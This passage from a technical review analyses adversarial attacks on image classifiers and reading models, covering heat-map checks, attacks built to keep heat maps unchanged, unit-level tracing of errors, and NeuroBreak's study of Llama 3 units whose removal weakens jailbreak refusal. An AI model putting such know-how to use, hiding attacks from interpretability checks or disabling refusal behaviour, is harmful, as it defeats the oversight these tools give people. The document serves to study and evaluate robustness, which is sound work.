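| Iterative fast gradient sign | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| EAD | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Structured | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Confining the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the number of values it changed by 92% and increased its l2 norm by only 4%. It still succeeded on every image, as did EAD and the structured attack, while the sign-based attack succeeded on 96.7%. The structured attack found a smaller perturbation when confined. It could have found the same perturbation without the restriction, so its unconfined search had probably stopped short of the best solution.

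In a second experiment, the researchers allowed changes only inside the mask for the true label. In one example, a structured attack makes the model classify a flatworm as a "knot". The restriction raised the largest l2 norm in any one region almost fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.2. The unrestricted perturbation had promoted "knot" mainly outside the flatworm's strongest region, so the confined attack had to produce the same result from a less effective location.

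Any attack confined to a smaller area might need larger changes, so a proper control would confine the attack to a random area of the same size. But the smaller area probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the first experiment, the structured attack changed only about 7% of the values on average, far less than a 30% mask allows, and its perturbations got smaller. The flatworm is a single example, but it supports the view that a targeted attack needs access to places where it can build evidence for the target.

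### The patent's tool

IBM's patent combines the measures and the display into a tool that evaluates a model and then retrains it. The tool takes two sets of inputs, the model's training images and a set of adversarial examples with their true and target labels. It has four modules and passes its output to a training system:

1. The sensitivity module runs the model on the adversarial examples and calculates promotion, suppression and their ratio for each region.
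2. The visualisation module computes the activation maps, draws the white, black and grey squares over them, and displays the result to the user.
3. The validation module computes interpretability scores and selects the perturbations that exceed a threshold.
4. The dataset module adds similar perturbations to the corresponding areas of training images, keeps the correct labels, and adds the new images to the training set.
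5. The training system retrains the model on the enlarged set. The retrained model then replaces the original in the cognitive system's pipeline.

The patent's first claim covers only the measurement and the display. Later claims add retraining, and in one of them the tool generates the new images and trains the model automatically.

The dataset module is the least developed part. IBM's example of a suitable perturbation is noise injected into the selected area. But even in the right place, noise is much weaker than a perturbation optimised against the model, so a model that withstands the noise may still fail under attack. The right place also differs between images. The overlay for one photograph might mark the upper left corner because a dog's face is there, but the same corner of another photograph may contain only sky.

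The tool could compute a separate overlay for every training image, but scoring the regions of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images at 530 passes each would take about 636 million passes, in addition to the attacks themselves. Retraining also changes which regions are sensitive. The loop in IBM's flowchart runs only once, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps making new adversarial examples as the model changes.

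IBM also proposes using the interpretability score to reject suspicious inputs, such as those with a high score on the target label. This cannot work as described on a live system, because calculating the score requires the perturbation and the relevant label. A system that receives an altered photograph does not have the original, which it would need to subtract to find the perturbation, or the attacker's target label.

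### Evidence that the method hardens a model

The patent reports no test of a retrained model. In their robustness experiment, Xu and colleagues switched off units inside the network rather than retraining it on perturbed regions. Neither document therefore provides direct evidence that IBM's loop hardens a model.

The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of training. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained networks to keep their activation maps stable when an attacker perturbs the image. During training they searched for the perturbation that changed the maps most and penalised the network for the change. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a close relative of the iterative fast gradient sign method. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

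| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 6% |
| Adversarial training | 72% | 17% |
| Stable map for the true label only | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Stable maps for the true label and the others | 73.5% | 27% |

Keeping the maps stable clearly helped compared with ordinary training. Its ten-point advantage over adversarial training is less impressive, because with only 200 test images the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 21% to 34% for stable maps and 12% to 23% for adversarial training. The adversarial training was also unusually poor, since RobustBench lists 44% for an adversarially trained network from 2018, at the same budget and under a stronger set of attacks. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did better up to the budget used in training, and stable maps did better at larger budgets.

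These experiments support a link between activation maps and robustness, but they do not test whether engineers should choose training perturbations by region, because the attack used in training can change the whole image. A direct test would train three models on equal numbers of adversarial examples, with perturbations in the sensitive regions for the first, in random regions of the same size for the second, and anywhere in the image for the third.

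### From overlap to cause

IBM states that activation maps can explain the effects of perturbations visually. The reasoning behind this has several steps:

1. An activation map shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on.
2. It continues to do so when the image is adversarial.
3. The perturbation falls on the strongest part of the map more than chance would predict.
4. A perturbation that falls there has its effect there.
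5. The attack therefore fools the classifier by changing the parts it relies on.

The claim about chance holds for the structured attack if its scores exceed those of an evenly spread perturbation, which depend on the size of the mask. The inference from location to effect is weaker because the score measures the size of the perturbation inside the mask, and size accounts for only part of the effect on the logits. A large change inside the mask might do nothing, while a small one outside it might change the prediction. The white and black squares are better evidence because they come from removing parts of the perturbation. An evaluator could test the mask in the same way, by restoring all the original pixels inside it and comparing the result with that of restoring an equally large random area.

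#### Do the maps depend on the model?

Some heat maps look convincing even though they depend little on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce very different maps after either change.

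Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back to the pixels, failed, and so did a combination of the two methods. The guided backpropagation map of a bird on Inception v3 hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

Even the passing result depends on how one compares the maps. On a measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that visual inspection is unreliable. Maps from another method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals.

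*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed the test. A method can therefore fail the original test because the task was unsuitable. Researchers still use the test; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new kind of image classifier.

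The formula for the activation maps in the IBM work gives stronger assurance than either test that the maps depend on the model, because each class's map averages to that class's logit. But like any set of local scores from the last layer, the map shows only approximately which pixels produced the evidence.

#### Fooling the model and the map together

An attacker can also design a perturbation to control the map. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built attacks designed to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label and to make the heat map look the way the attacker wanted. They assumed full access to the classifier and the heat-map method, and tested 1,000 ImageNet images on each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

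With class activation maps, the attack fooled both classifiers on every image, and the maps looked the same as those of the original photographs. Across four heat-map methods, the attack changed the maps at least 60% less, on average, than ordinary projected gradient descent did. The attack gave similar results on a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, where a doctor might use the map to check the diagnosis.

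Zhang and colleagues then gave the attack arbitrary maps to imitate, such as a rectangle or circle at a random position. It still fooled ResNet on every image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activation maps differed from the chosen shape by an average of 0.04 per pixel, and from the original photograph's map by 0.50. In another test, the attack made the classifier output one wrong class and produced a map like that of an image from a different class.

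These results are consistent with the formula. The logits changed but the displayed map did not, because the display shows the map for the predicted label, which was "dog" before the attack and "cat" afterwards. In the earlier example, an attacker could give "cat" the values (8, 4, 1, 1), the same values "dog" had originally. The displayed map would still average 3.5, and the attack would succeed as long as the map for "dog" now averaged less than that. An engineer who looked only at the map for the predicted label would see no change.

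Whether this undermines IBM's method depends on who controls the attack. Engineers who test their own model with the four standard attacks can use the maps, since none of those attacks is designed to disguise its effect on them. They also have the original photograph, so they can take the mask from its map for the true label, and no perturbation can alter that map. A live system has only the incoming image, and an attacker who knows about the display can control what it shows.

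Using several kinds of heat map together might make such attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues found that inputs built to deceive one method usually failed to deceive the others. But inputs built to preserve the activation map also partly preserved the maps of two other methods, changing them by 0.18 and 0.13, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for an ordinary attack. An attacker could also target all the methods at once, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work.

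#### Comparing the maps for both labels

Xu and colleagues replied to this work in 2019. They argued that an attack may be easy to hide from the map for the predicted label, but that the maps for the true label and the target label each differ between the original and the adversarial image. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to keep both of those maps unchanged. This was a suggestion based on their examples, and at that point they had not tried to build such an attack.

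Boopathy and colleagues tested it in 2020. Two of them, Sijia Liu and Gaoyuan Zhang, had also worked on the 2019 paper, so the test was not independent. Their measure of the change in the maps, with each map scaled so that its values add up to the logit, is

D = ½ (total absolute change in the true label's map + total absolute change in the target label's map)

They proved that every successful attack satisfies

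D ≥ ½ (true label's logit − target label's logit), both on the original image

If a map's values sum to a logit, the total absolute change in the map is at least as large as the change in the logit. To succeed, an attack must close the gap between the two logits by lowering one, raising the other, or both. The total absolute changes in the two maps must therefore add up to at least the original gap, so D, which is half their sum, is at least half that gap.

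In the dog and cat example, the original logits are 3.5 and 3, so D must be at least 0.25. When the values are divided by four, the number of positions, the attack in the table changes the true label's map by a total of 1.5 and the target's by 2, so D is 1.75.

The researchers also tried to build attacks that fooled the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible. On a photograph of a monkey that the attack turned into a "fish", a larger perturbation budget made it easier to preserve the true label's map alone, but the map for "fish" then changed even more than under an ordinary attack. When the attack had to minimise D, the remaining change stayed large as the budget grew. The training results are consistent with this. Stabilising only the true label's map gave a robust accuracy of 6.5% on CIFAR-10, against 27% when the other labels' maps were included.

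So the reply is correct that an attack must change the values of at least one map, but people may not notice the change. Suppose an attack multiplies every value in the original "dog" map by 0.9 and every value in the "cat" map by 1.1. The logits become 3.15 and 3.3, and the attack succeeds with D at only 0.325. If the display scales each map to its own peak, both maps look the same as before. On a shared scale, the colours shift by about a tenth. The masks don't change, because the same pixels remain in the top 30%.

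In 2018, Zhang and colleagues made a similar point about a related bound for integrated gradients. A successful attack must change the map by some minimum amount, but it can stay hidden if that minimum is smaller than the change a defender would tolerate. The minimum is smallest for images the classifier was already unsure about.

A live system also cannot calculate D, because it has neither the original image nor the target label. Boopathy and colleagues dealt with the missing label during training by weighting all the other classes by their predicted probability, but they still had the original images. The two-label comparison is therefore sound for studying attacks whose originals are available, but a deployed system cannot use it to detect them.

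## Internal effect: which units and layers carry the error

An activation map shows where evidence for a label appears in a classifier's last layers. By then the perturbation has passed through dozens of layers, and a change too small to notice has become strong evidence for the wrong label. Researchers compare the activations of the network's units on the original and adversarial photographs to find out in which layers this happens.

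Most of the methods described here date from 2018 to 2023 and were built for convolutional networks. Work on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, came later. Each unit of a convolutional network detects one learned feature, like the two in the dog and cat example, and its activations show how strongly that feature is present at each position on a grid over the image.

### Matching units to concepts

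In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published network dissection, a way to find units that respond to things people have names for. It uses Broden, a collection of images whose pixels carry labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method enlarges the activation grid to the size of the image and keeps only the strongest activations across the whole collection, which Xu and colleagues set at the top 5%. The positions that remain form the unit's mask. The unit's overlap with a concept is

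overlap = pixels in both the mask and the concept's label ÷ pixels in at least one of them

with the pixels counted over all images. If a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and 400 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 400 ÷ 1,200, or 0.33. Xu and colleagues call a unit a concept detector if its best overlap exceeds 0.04. That is a low bar, since two areas of 1,000 pixels each pass it by sharing 77.

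To measure a unit's sensitivity to attack, they compare its masks M on the original image and the adversarial example:

sensitivity = average over images of ‖M(x₀) − M(x′)‖₂

A mask contains only zeros and ones, so this norm is the square root of the number of pixels that switched. If an attack removes 60 pixels from a lamp detector's mask and adds 40 elsewhere, the norm is √100 = 10. Added and removed pixels count equally, so the norm does not show whether the attack suppressed or increased the unit's activation.

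Xu and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 with untargeted projected gradient descent and ranked the units in each of four layers by sensitivity. For the 10 to 100 most sensitive units, they added up each unit's average overlap with all concepts and compared the total with the totals for random groups of the same size. The p-value, which is the probability that a random group's total would be at least as high, was below 0.05 in most cases, so the sensitive units were usually more interpretable than chance would explain. The link between sensitivity and interpretability was clearer in the two deeper layers and for larger groups.

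The test's design partly explains both trends. If sensitive units exceed the average overlap by half a standard deviation, p is about 0.06 for a group of 10 and less than one in a million for a group of 100, even though the link is equally strong in both. A group of 100 units is also 39% of the shallowest layer but only 5% of the deepest, so the deep group contains only extreme cases. The finding that sensitive units tend to be interpretable is therefore better supported than the comparison between layers.

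When one attack made the model classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", an early unit for the colour orange responded less. When another made it classify an airliner as a "seashore", the unit for blue kept responding, presumably because sky and sea are both blue. In the last layers, the detectors for lamps and airplanes weakened while those for sofas and beaches grew stronger, the same suppression and promotion seen in image regions.

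### Following the error through the layers

Dissection treats each unit separately. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018; extended version 2020) presents AEVis, a tool that extracts the units critical to a prediction and the connections between them, then compares these paths for normal and adversarial images. The researchers developed AEVis with members of a team that had won two contests for attacks on image classifiers.

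Picking the most active units does not work. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, the most active unit responded to the ball, which has little to do with the label. AEVis looks instead for the smallest set of units S that would preserve the prediction by itself:

minimise (p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(x) is the prediction with all units, p(x; S) is the prediction with only the units in S, |S| is the number of units in S, and λ sets the penalty for a large set. Because there are too many sets to try them all, AEVis handles one layer at a time and allows a unit to be partly included. It estimates the effect of leaving a unit out by multiplying the unit's activation by the slope of the prediction with respect to that activation, and it computes all the slopes in one backward pass.

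Suppose the ball unit has an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.001. Removing it should change the prediction by about 0.01. Removing a unit for dogs' heads with an activation of 6 and a slope of 0.1 should change the prediction by about 0.6, so AEVis would keep that unit and drop the ball unit. These are estimates, because the slope may change as the activation falls to zero.

The attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.9%. In the main case, it made the network label a panda image "guenon", a kind of monkey. An expert who had helped design AEVis collected 11 panda images that were all misclassified this way and compared their paths through the network before and after the attack. AEVis draws the network as a chain of layers, with a dot in each layer showing how similar the normal and adversarial activations are. The similarity stayed near 1 through the early layers, dropped sharply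 at one layer, and fell to about 0 by the end.

In the layer where it dropped, the unit that had lost the most activation responds to black patches resembling a panda's ears. In the next layer the expert expanded, a unit for pandas' faces had also lost activation, as had a face unit in the layer with the highest-level features. The network therefore detected no face, which was its main evidence for "panda".

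The network chose a monkey because, compared with normal photographs of guenons, the adversarial panda strongly activated a unit for monkeys' faces in the top right corner of the image. That corner contained a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, much like the markings on a guenon's face. Another network, VGG-16, classified the same image as a beagle because a unit for beagles' black noses responded to the panda's ear. The path of an error therefore depends on both the network and the image.

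Liu and colleagues call the missing ear the root cause because an ear unit and a face unit both stopped responding, but an earlier change could have caused both failures. They compared layers using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It can stay near 1 even when the early layers are affected. For example, a change with one tenth the magnitude of the original list, at right angles to it, lowers the similarity only to 0.995. The error may therefore begin well before the layer where the similarity visibly drops.

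In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each unit's output changed under attacks with ten different target labels. The attacks disturbed much the same early-layer units whatever the target, but the late-layer units they affected differed from target to target. This suggests that attacks first exploit weaknesses common to all the targets and become specific to a label only in later layers.

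*Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses one graph to show how an attack changes which units are active. Suppressed units, active on normal images but not on attacked ones, appear in blue on the left. Emphasised units, active only under attack, appear in orange on the right, and units active in both cases appear in purple between them. Each unit comes with a synthetic picture of the pattern that activates it most, and lines connect it to the units in the previous layer that influence it most.

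Massif demonstrates an attack that makes a model classify pandas as armadillos. Three emphasised units in one late layer respond to scales, basket patterns and bumpy textures, all of which resemble an armadillo's skin. The "bumpy texture" unit gets its input from a unit for black circles, shown in purple, and three units shown in orange, for spider legs, granular textures and a white dog's face. Massif also repeats the attack at different strengths and places the units that respond to weak attacks nearest the middle. Of the three units, the one for scales responds to the weakest attack, so it is the easiest to manipulate.

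### The exact sum in the last layer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider path extraction too intricate and look only at the last convolutional layer. The advantage of this layer is that only the weighted sum behind the activation maps comes after it. If aₖ is unit *k*'s average activation over the image, wₖ its weight for the class and b a constant, then

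logit = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The weights and the constant are the same for both images. Subtracting the original's logit from the adversarial example's therefore removes the constant and leaves

change in logit = w₁(a′₁ − a₁) + w₂(a′₂ − a₂) + … + wₙ(a′ₙ − aₙ)

Each term belongs to one unit, and the terms add up exactly because the layer is linear. Units cannot interact here as image regions can. In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, the two units have weights of 2 and 1 for "dog" and 1 and 3 for "cat":

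| Unit | Average activation, before and after | Change in "dog" logit | Change in "cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1.0 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Total | | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The totals match the logits, which went from 3.5 to 3 for "dog" and from 3 to 4 for "cat". Unit 2 accounted for most of the change, although both averages moved by the same amount.

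The sum is exact only if both images use the weights of the same class. Li and colleagues' display appears to multiply the original's activations by the true label's weights and the adversarial example's by the wrong label's. For the two units, this gives 3 and 0.5 before the attack and 1 and 3 after it. The differences add up to 0.5, which is not the change in either logit. A unit can also look affected when the attack did not change its activation. If its activation stays at 2 and its weights are 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", its value falls from 6 to 2. An engineer can avoid this by making one chart for each label.

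Li and colleagues draw a band for each class, which is a confidence interval for a unit's value over that class's images, and rank units by the gap between the two bands. They found this more stable than ranking by the difference between the two images. But this ranking is the same for every plane misclassified as a car, so it mainly identifies units that distinguish planes from cars. Only the curves for a given photograph show whether the attack used those units there.

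In the plane and car case, the curves matched the ranking. In a ResNet-18 with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, unit 476 responded to the wheels of planes and unit 214 to the wheels of cars. When an attack made the network classify a plane as a car, unit 476 stopped responding and unit 214 responded to the plane's wheels. When another attack made it classify a car as a plane, the reverse happened. The network still detected wheels after each attack but attributed them to the wrong vehicle.

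Another of their examples is less convincing. When an attack made the model classify a cat as a dog, unit 403 kept almost the same value, but its strongest response moved from the cat's face to its feet. Li and colleagues say this shift helps explain the error. However, averaging discards position, so if the unit's average activation stayed the same, the shift did not affect any logit and did not contribute to the error. The shift may still be a trace of what the attack did in earlier layers.

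### Correlation and cause

For the last layer, the sum gives each unit's exact contribution to the logits, but not the reason its activation changed. To find that reason, an engineer has to go back to the earlier layers, where no exact sum exists, and intervene there to establish a cause.

For the panda, an engineer could run the network on the adversarial image but give the ear unit its activations from the original. If the face unit recovers and the label returns to "panda", the attack depended on silencing the ear unit. The engineer could also run the network on the original image but give the ear unit its adversarial activations. If the face unit's activation then drops, silencing the ear unit is enough to suppress the face unit. The engineer should repeat both tests on other units from the same layer for comparison, since disturbing any unit may have some effect.

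A negative result would be harder to interpret, because many units have similar functions and restoring one may change nothing while the others are still wrong. Li and colleagues, for example, found a cluster of 36 units that all failed to detect the face of the adversarial cat. As with interchangeable image regions, the remedy is to test units in groups.

Neither AEVis nor Massif includes such a test. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete units and see the result, but had not built this feature when they published. Li and colleagues replaced regions of the image, but calculated the effects of units from the weights.

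How much a unit changes under attack is a weak guide to how much it contributes to the error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ranked the units in VGG-16's second-to-last layer both by how much they changed and by their contribution, measured as activation times weight. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They conclude that the sensitive units contribute most to the error, but at that correlation many units could change a lot and contribute little.

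Their intervention is more informative. In one network, they scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units. In a control network, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen less sensitive units. At 95% of normal output, both networks did about equally well on ordinary images, but the first did better under attack. At about 70%, the first could no longer classify ordinary images, while the control still could. Evidently, the network also needs the units that carry the error to classify ordinary images.

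Xu and colleagues went further and switched units off. They masked ten units in the last convolutional layer of their network, chosen because they were both sensitive and interpretable, and compared the result with masking ten random units. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under projected gradient descent with increasing numbers of steps:

| Units masked | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
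|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Ten random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive and interpretable | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

Masking random units did not help, so these particular units contributed to the attack's success. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary. The test had no comparison group of sensitive units that match no concept, so it can't show that interpretability matters. Accuracy was also still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. An adaptive attack would be a harder test, because it might work through other units.

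#### Repairing units one layer at a time

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of intervention into an automatic repair. It records which units are active, and how strongly, on normal and adversarial inputs. It trains a second network to distinguish the two kinds of record and notes which units that network relies on. Without changing the weights, it then switches off units that are active only under attack and resets other suspicious ones to a typical value from normal inputs, usually the average. It keeps a repair only if accuracy under attack rises by more than accuracy on normal inputs falls.

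Because the researchers repaired each layer separately, their results also bear on where the error can be stopped. These are accuracies under projected gradient descent for a small network that reads handwritten digits and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Layer repaired | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 0 (earliest) | 65.8% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 13.0% |
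| 3 | – | 60.7% |
| 4 | – | 46.2% |
| 5 | – | 7.6% |
| 6 | – | 7.5% |
| All | 73.8% | 63.3% |

Repairs to early layers helped most in the digit network, but Ben Hmida and colleagues' general conclusion that early repairs help most does not hold for ResNet-18, where nearly all the benefit came from layers 3 and 4, in the middle. Repairs to the last two layers did almost nothing. One likely reason is that a unit reset to its average no longer reflects the current image, so resetting units late in the network leaves little with which to correct the label.

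The units to repair also depend on the attack. On ResNet-18, a repair fitted to the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, raised accuracy under projected gradient descent to 66%. A repair fitted to Square, a black-box attack, raised it to only 11%.

These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence about individual units than Xu and colleagues' results for ten units, because the repaired network was compared with the unrepaired one, not with a network given the same number of random repairs, and the selection rule keeps any repair that helps. On ResNet-18, typical values proved hard to choose, so the researchers added a detector and applied the repairs only to inputs it flagged as adversarial. An attacker who could evade the detector would face the unrepaired network.

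### Transformers

The last-layer sum applies to any classifier that ends in a linear layer, including transformers that classify images. Tracing an error through a transformer's earlier layers takes different tools. DeepProv's tests covered only older kinds of network. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces successful jailbreaks in Llama 3, a language model, using the version with 8 billion parameters.

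A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, for each piece of text, and every layer adds something to it. Much of the addition comes from feed-forward units. Each of these has a fixed output vector vᵢ and an activation mᵢ that depends on the text, and together they add m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … to the state. To find out what this means for safety, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's state to predict whether a jailbreak would yield harmful output. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. The classifier's weights form a vector h that points in the "harmful" direction, and a unit's push in that direction is

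push = mᵢ(vᵢ · h) ÷ ‖h‖

Each feed-forward unit's push is again its activation times its weight. The pushes of all these units in a layer add up exactly to the distance they move the state towards harm, although later layers may undo or amplify this movement.

The formula also separates the direction of a unit's output vector from the direction in which the unit pushes the state. If (vᵢ · h) ÷ ‖h‖ is −0.5, the vector points away from harm. An activation of 2 then pushes the state by −1, away from harm, while an activation of −2 pushes it by +1, toward harm. NeuroBreak displays such reversals by arranging units around a circle in four groups, according to the directions of the vector and the push. It includes the units that matter most for refusing jailbreaks, except those that also matter most for general language tasks.

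The system lets users set units' activations to zero and rerun the model, which AEVis and Massif do not. In one case study, an expert examined AutoDAN, a jailbreak method. Successful and failed attempts looked alike in the early layers and separated in the middle ones. Switching off the protective units in every layer lowered the safety score (the share of jailbreaks that fail) from 0.6 to 0.2, with little loss of general ability. This is good evidence that those units help the model refuse.

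Switching off the harmful units in layer 32, the last layer, moved the model's state away from harm, as expected, but switching them off in all layers lowered the safety score to 0.5. The expert noticed that some harmful units in layer 22 had strong gradient links to units in layer 32, and inferred that these layer 22 units help to activate protective units in later layers.

The expert may be right, but a gradient link only estimates influence, like the slopes in AEVis. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 could also be general damage from switching off so many units. Switching off a random group of the same size would show whether it is. A more direct test would switch off only the harmful units in layer 22, then repeat the run with the protective units in layer 32 held at their normal activations. If the expert is right, safety should fall in the first run and recover in the second.

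## Success against question answering: when the answer should change and when it should not

Changing one word of a question or passage can change the right answer, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. An evaluator therefore has to know the right answer to the altered version before counting an attack on a question-answering model as a success.

### What replaces the pixel norm

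Of the four norms, only l0 has a close counterpart in text, which is the number of edited words. An attacker can change a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51, but can't move a word a hundredth of the way from "Paris" to "Madrid". A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an evaluator could measure distances between embeddings. But most points between two words' embeddings correspond to no word, so an attacker could not type them.

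Researchers therefore combine several measures. Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Deceiving question-answering models* (2025), which presents an attack called QA-Attack, use these among others:

- The modification rate is the share of words that the attack replaced, inserted or deleted. Five replacements in a passage of 100 words give 5%.
- Similarity of meaning compares embeddings of the original and altered texts.
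- Grammar error is the increase in the number of mistakes that a grammar checker finds.
- Perplexity measures fluency by how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each word. If every word had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. More predictable text scores lower.

None of these measures shows whether the right answer has stayed the same. Adding one word, "never", to "The museum is open on Mondays" leaves the sentence just as fluent but reverses the answer to a visitor's question. Conversely, an attack can make many edits that readers don't notice. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, replaced a quarter of the characters in passages with lookalikes from other alphabets. Two annotators could not tell the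 result from the original, but the number of questions that one model got wrong rose from 1,732 to 4,028.

People therefore have to check the altered text. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the words in each passage with words that had similar embeddings, annotators judged that 65% of the passages kept their meaning. For automatic paraphrases, the figure was 83%. These figures probably understate how often the passages still supported the right answer, because the researchers left the answer unchanged, and a passage can lose some of its meaning and still support the answer.

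### Exact match and F1

Code can grade short answers by comparing them with reference answers that people wrote. *SQuAD* (2016) introduced a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with an answer that appears word for word in the passage, and graded models with two measures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

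precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the answer has two, both of which appear in the reference. Precision is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several references, the model gets its best score against any of them. Differences like this one are the main reason people scored only 77.0% on exact match in the original test, compared with 86.8% on F1.

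Researchers still use both measures; *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, reports them for a set of questions asked in conversation. Neither measures meaning, so if the reference is "Prague" and an attack makes the model answer "not Prague", F1 is again 0.67. A fall in average F1 is also not a success rate, because it combines answers that became entirely wrong with answers that gained or lost a few words.

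### Two opposite failures

In oversensitivity, the meaning stays the same and the model changes its answer. In undersensitivity, the meaning changes in a way that should change the answer, and the model's answer stays the same. For a model that was right to begin with, the possible outcomes are:

| After the alteration | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the same | Right | Oversensitivity |
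| The right answer is different, or the question has no answer | Undersensitivity | Right, if the new answer is right |

Attacks on image classifiers normally test only whether the answer changes when it should stay the same. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, give an example of an answer that stays the same when it should change. They showed a model a photograph of a building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The model correctly answered "very". It still answered "very" when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

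An evaluator needs a separate success rate for each kind of failure. A model that answered "very" to every question would look perfectly robust in a test of oversensitivity alone, because its answer would never change. *DuReader_robust* (2020) measures oversensitivity as the share of paraphrased questions that changed a model's answer, which was about 16% to 22% for the Chinese reading models it tested. The answers changed more often when the paraphrase shared fewer words with the original question.

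Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, measured the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its answer when a change to the question should change it. They trained BERT, a Google language model, on a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, so it could reply that there was no answer. One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. Asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed after the Spanish attack, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

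The researchers searched for such questions by swapping names for other names, or words for others of the same grammatical type. They counted an attack as a success only if the model gave its old answer with a higher probability than before, so cases where it kept the answer but became slightly less confident did not count. Swapping words succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a small search and on up to 95% with a larger one. Swapping names succeeded on 34% with the smallest search and on more than half with larger ones.

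Many of the successful attacks did not expose real failures of the model. The researchers inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps but only 51% of the word swaps were valid. Another 15% of the word swaps left the right answer unchanged, so the model was right to repeat it, and the rest were ungrammatical or made no sense. If 51% of the attacks were also valid in the search that succeeded on 95% of the questions, that search found a valid attack for only about 48% of the questions. The true share that can be validly attacked could be higher, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid attack if it had continued.

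### Distracting sentences

The best-known early test of reading models left the question alone and added a sentence to the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built each sentence in four steps:

1. They changed names, numbers and other important words in the question. "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" became a question about Tadakatsu in 1881.
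2. They chose a false answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Chicago" for "Prague".
3. They combined the two into a statement that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881.
4. They paid people to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

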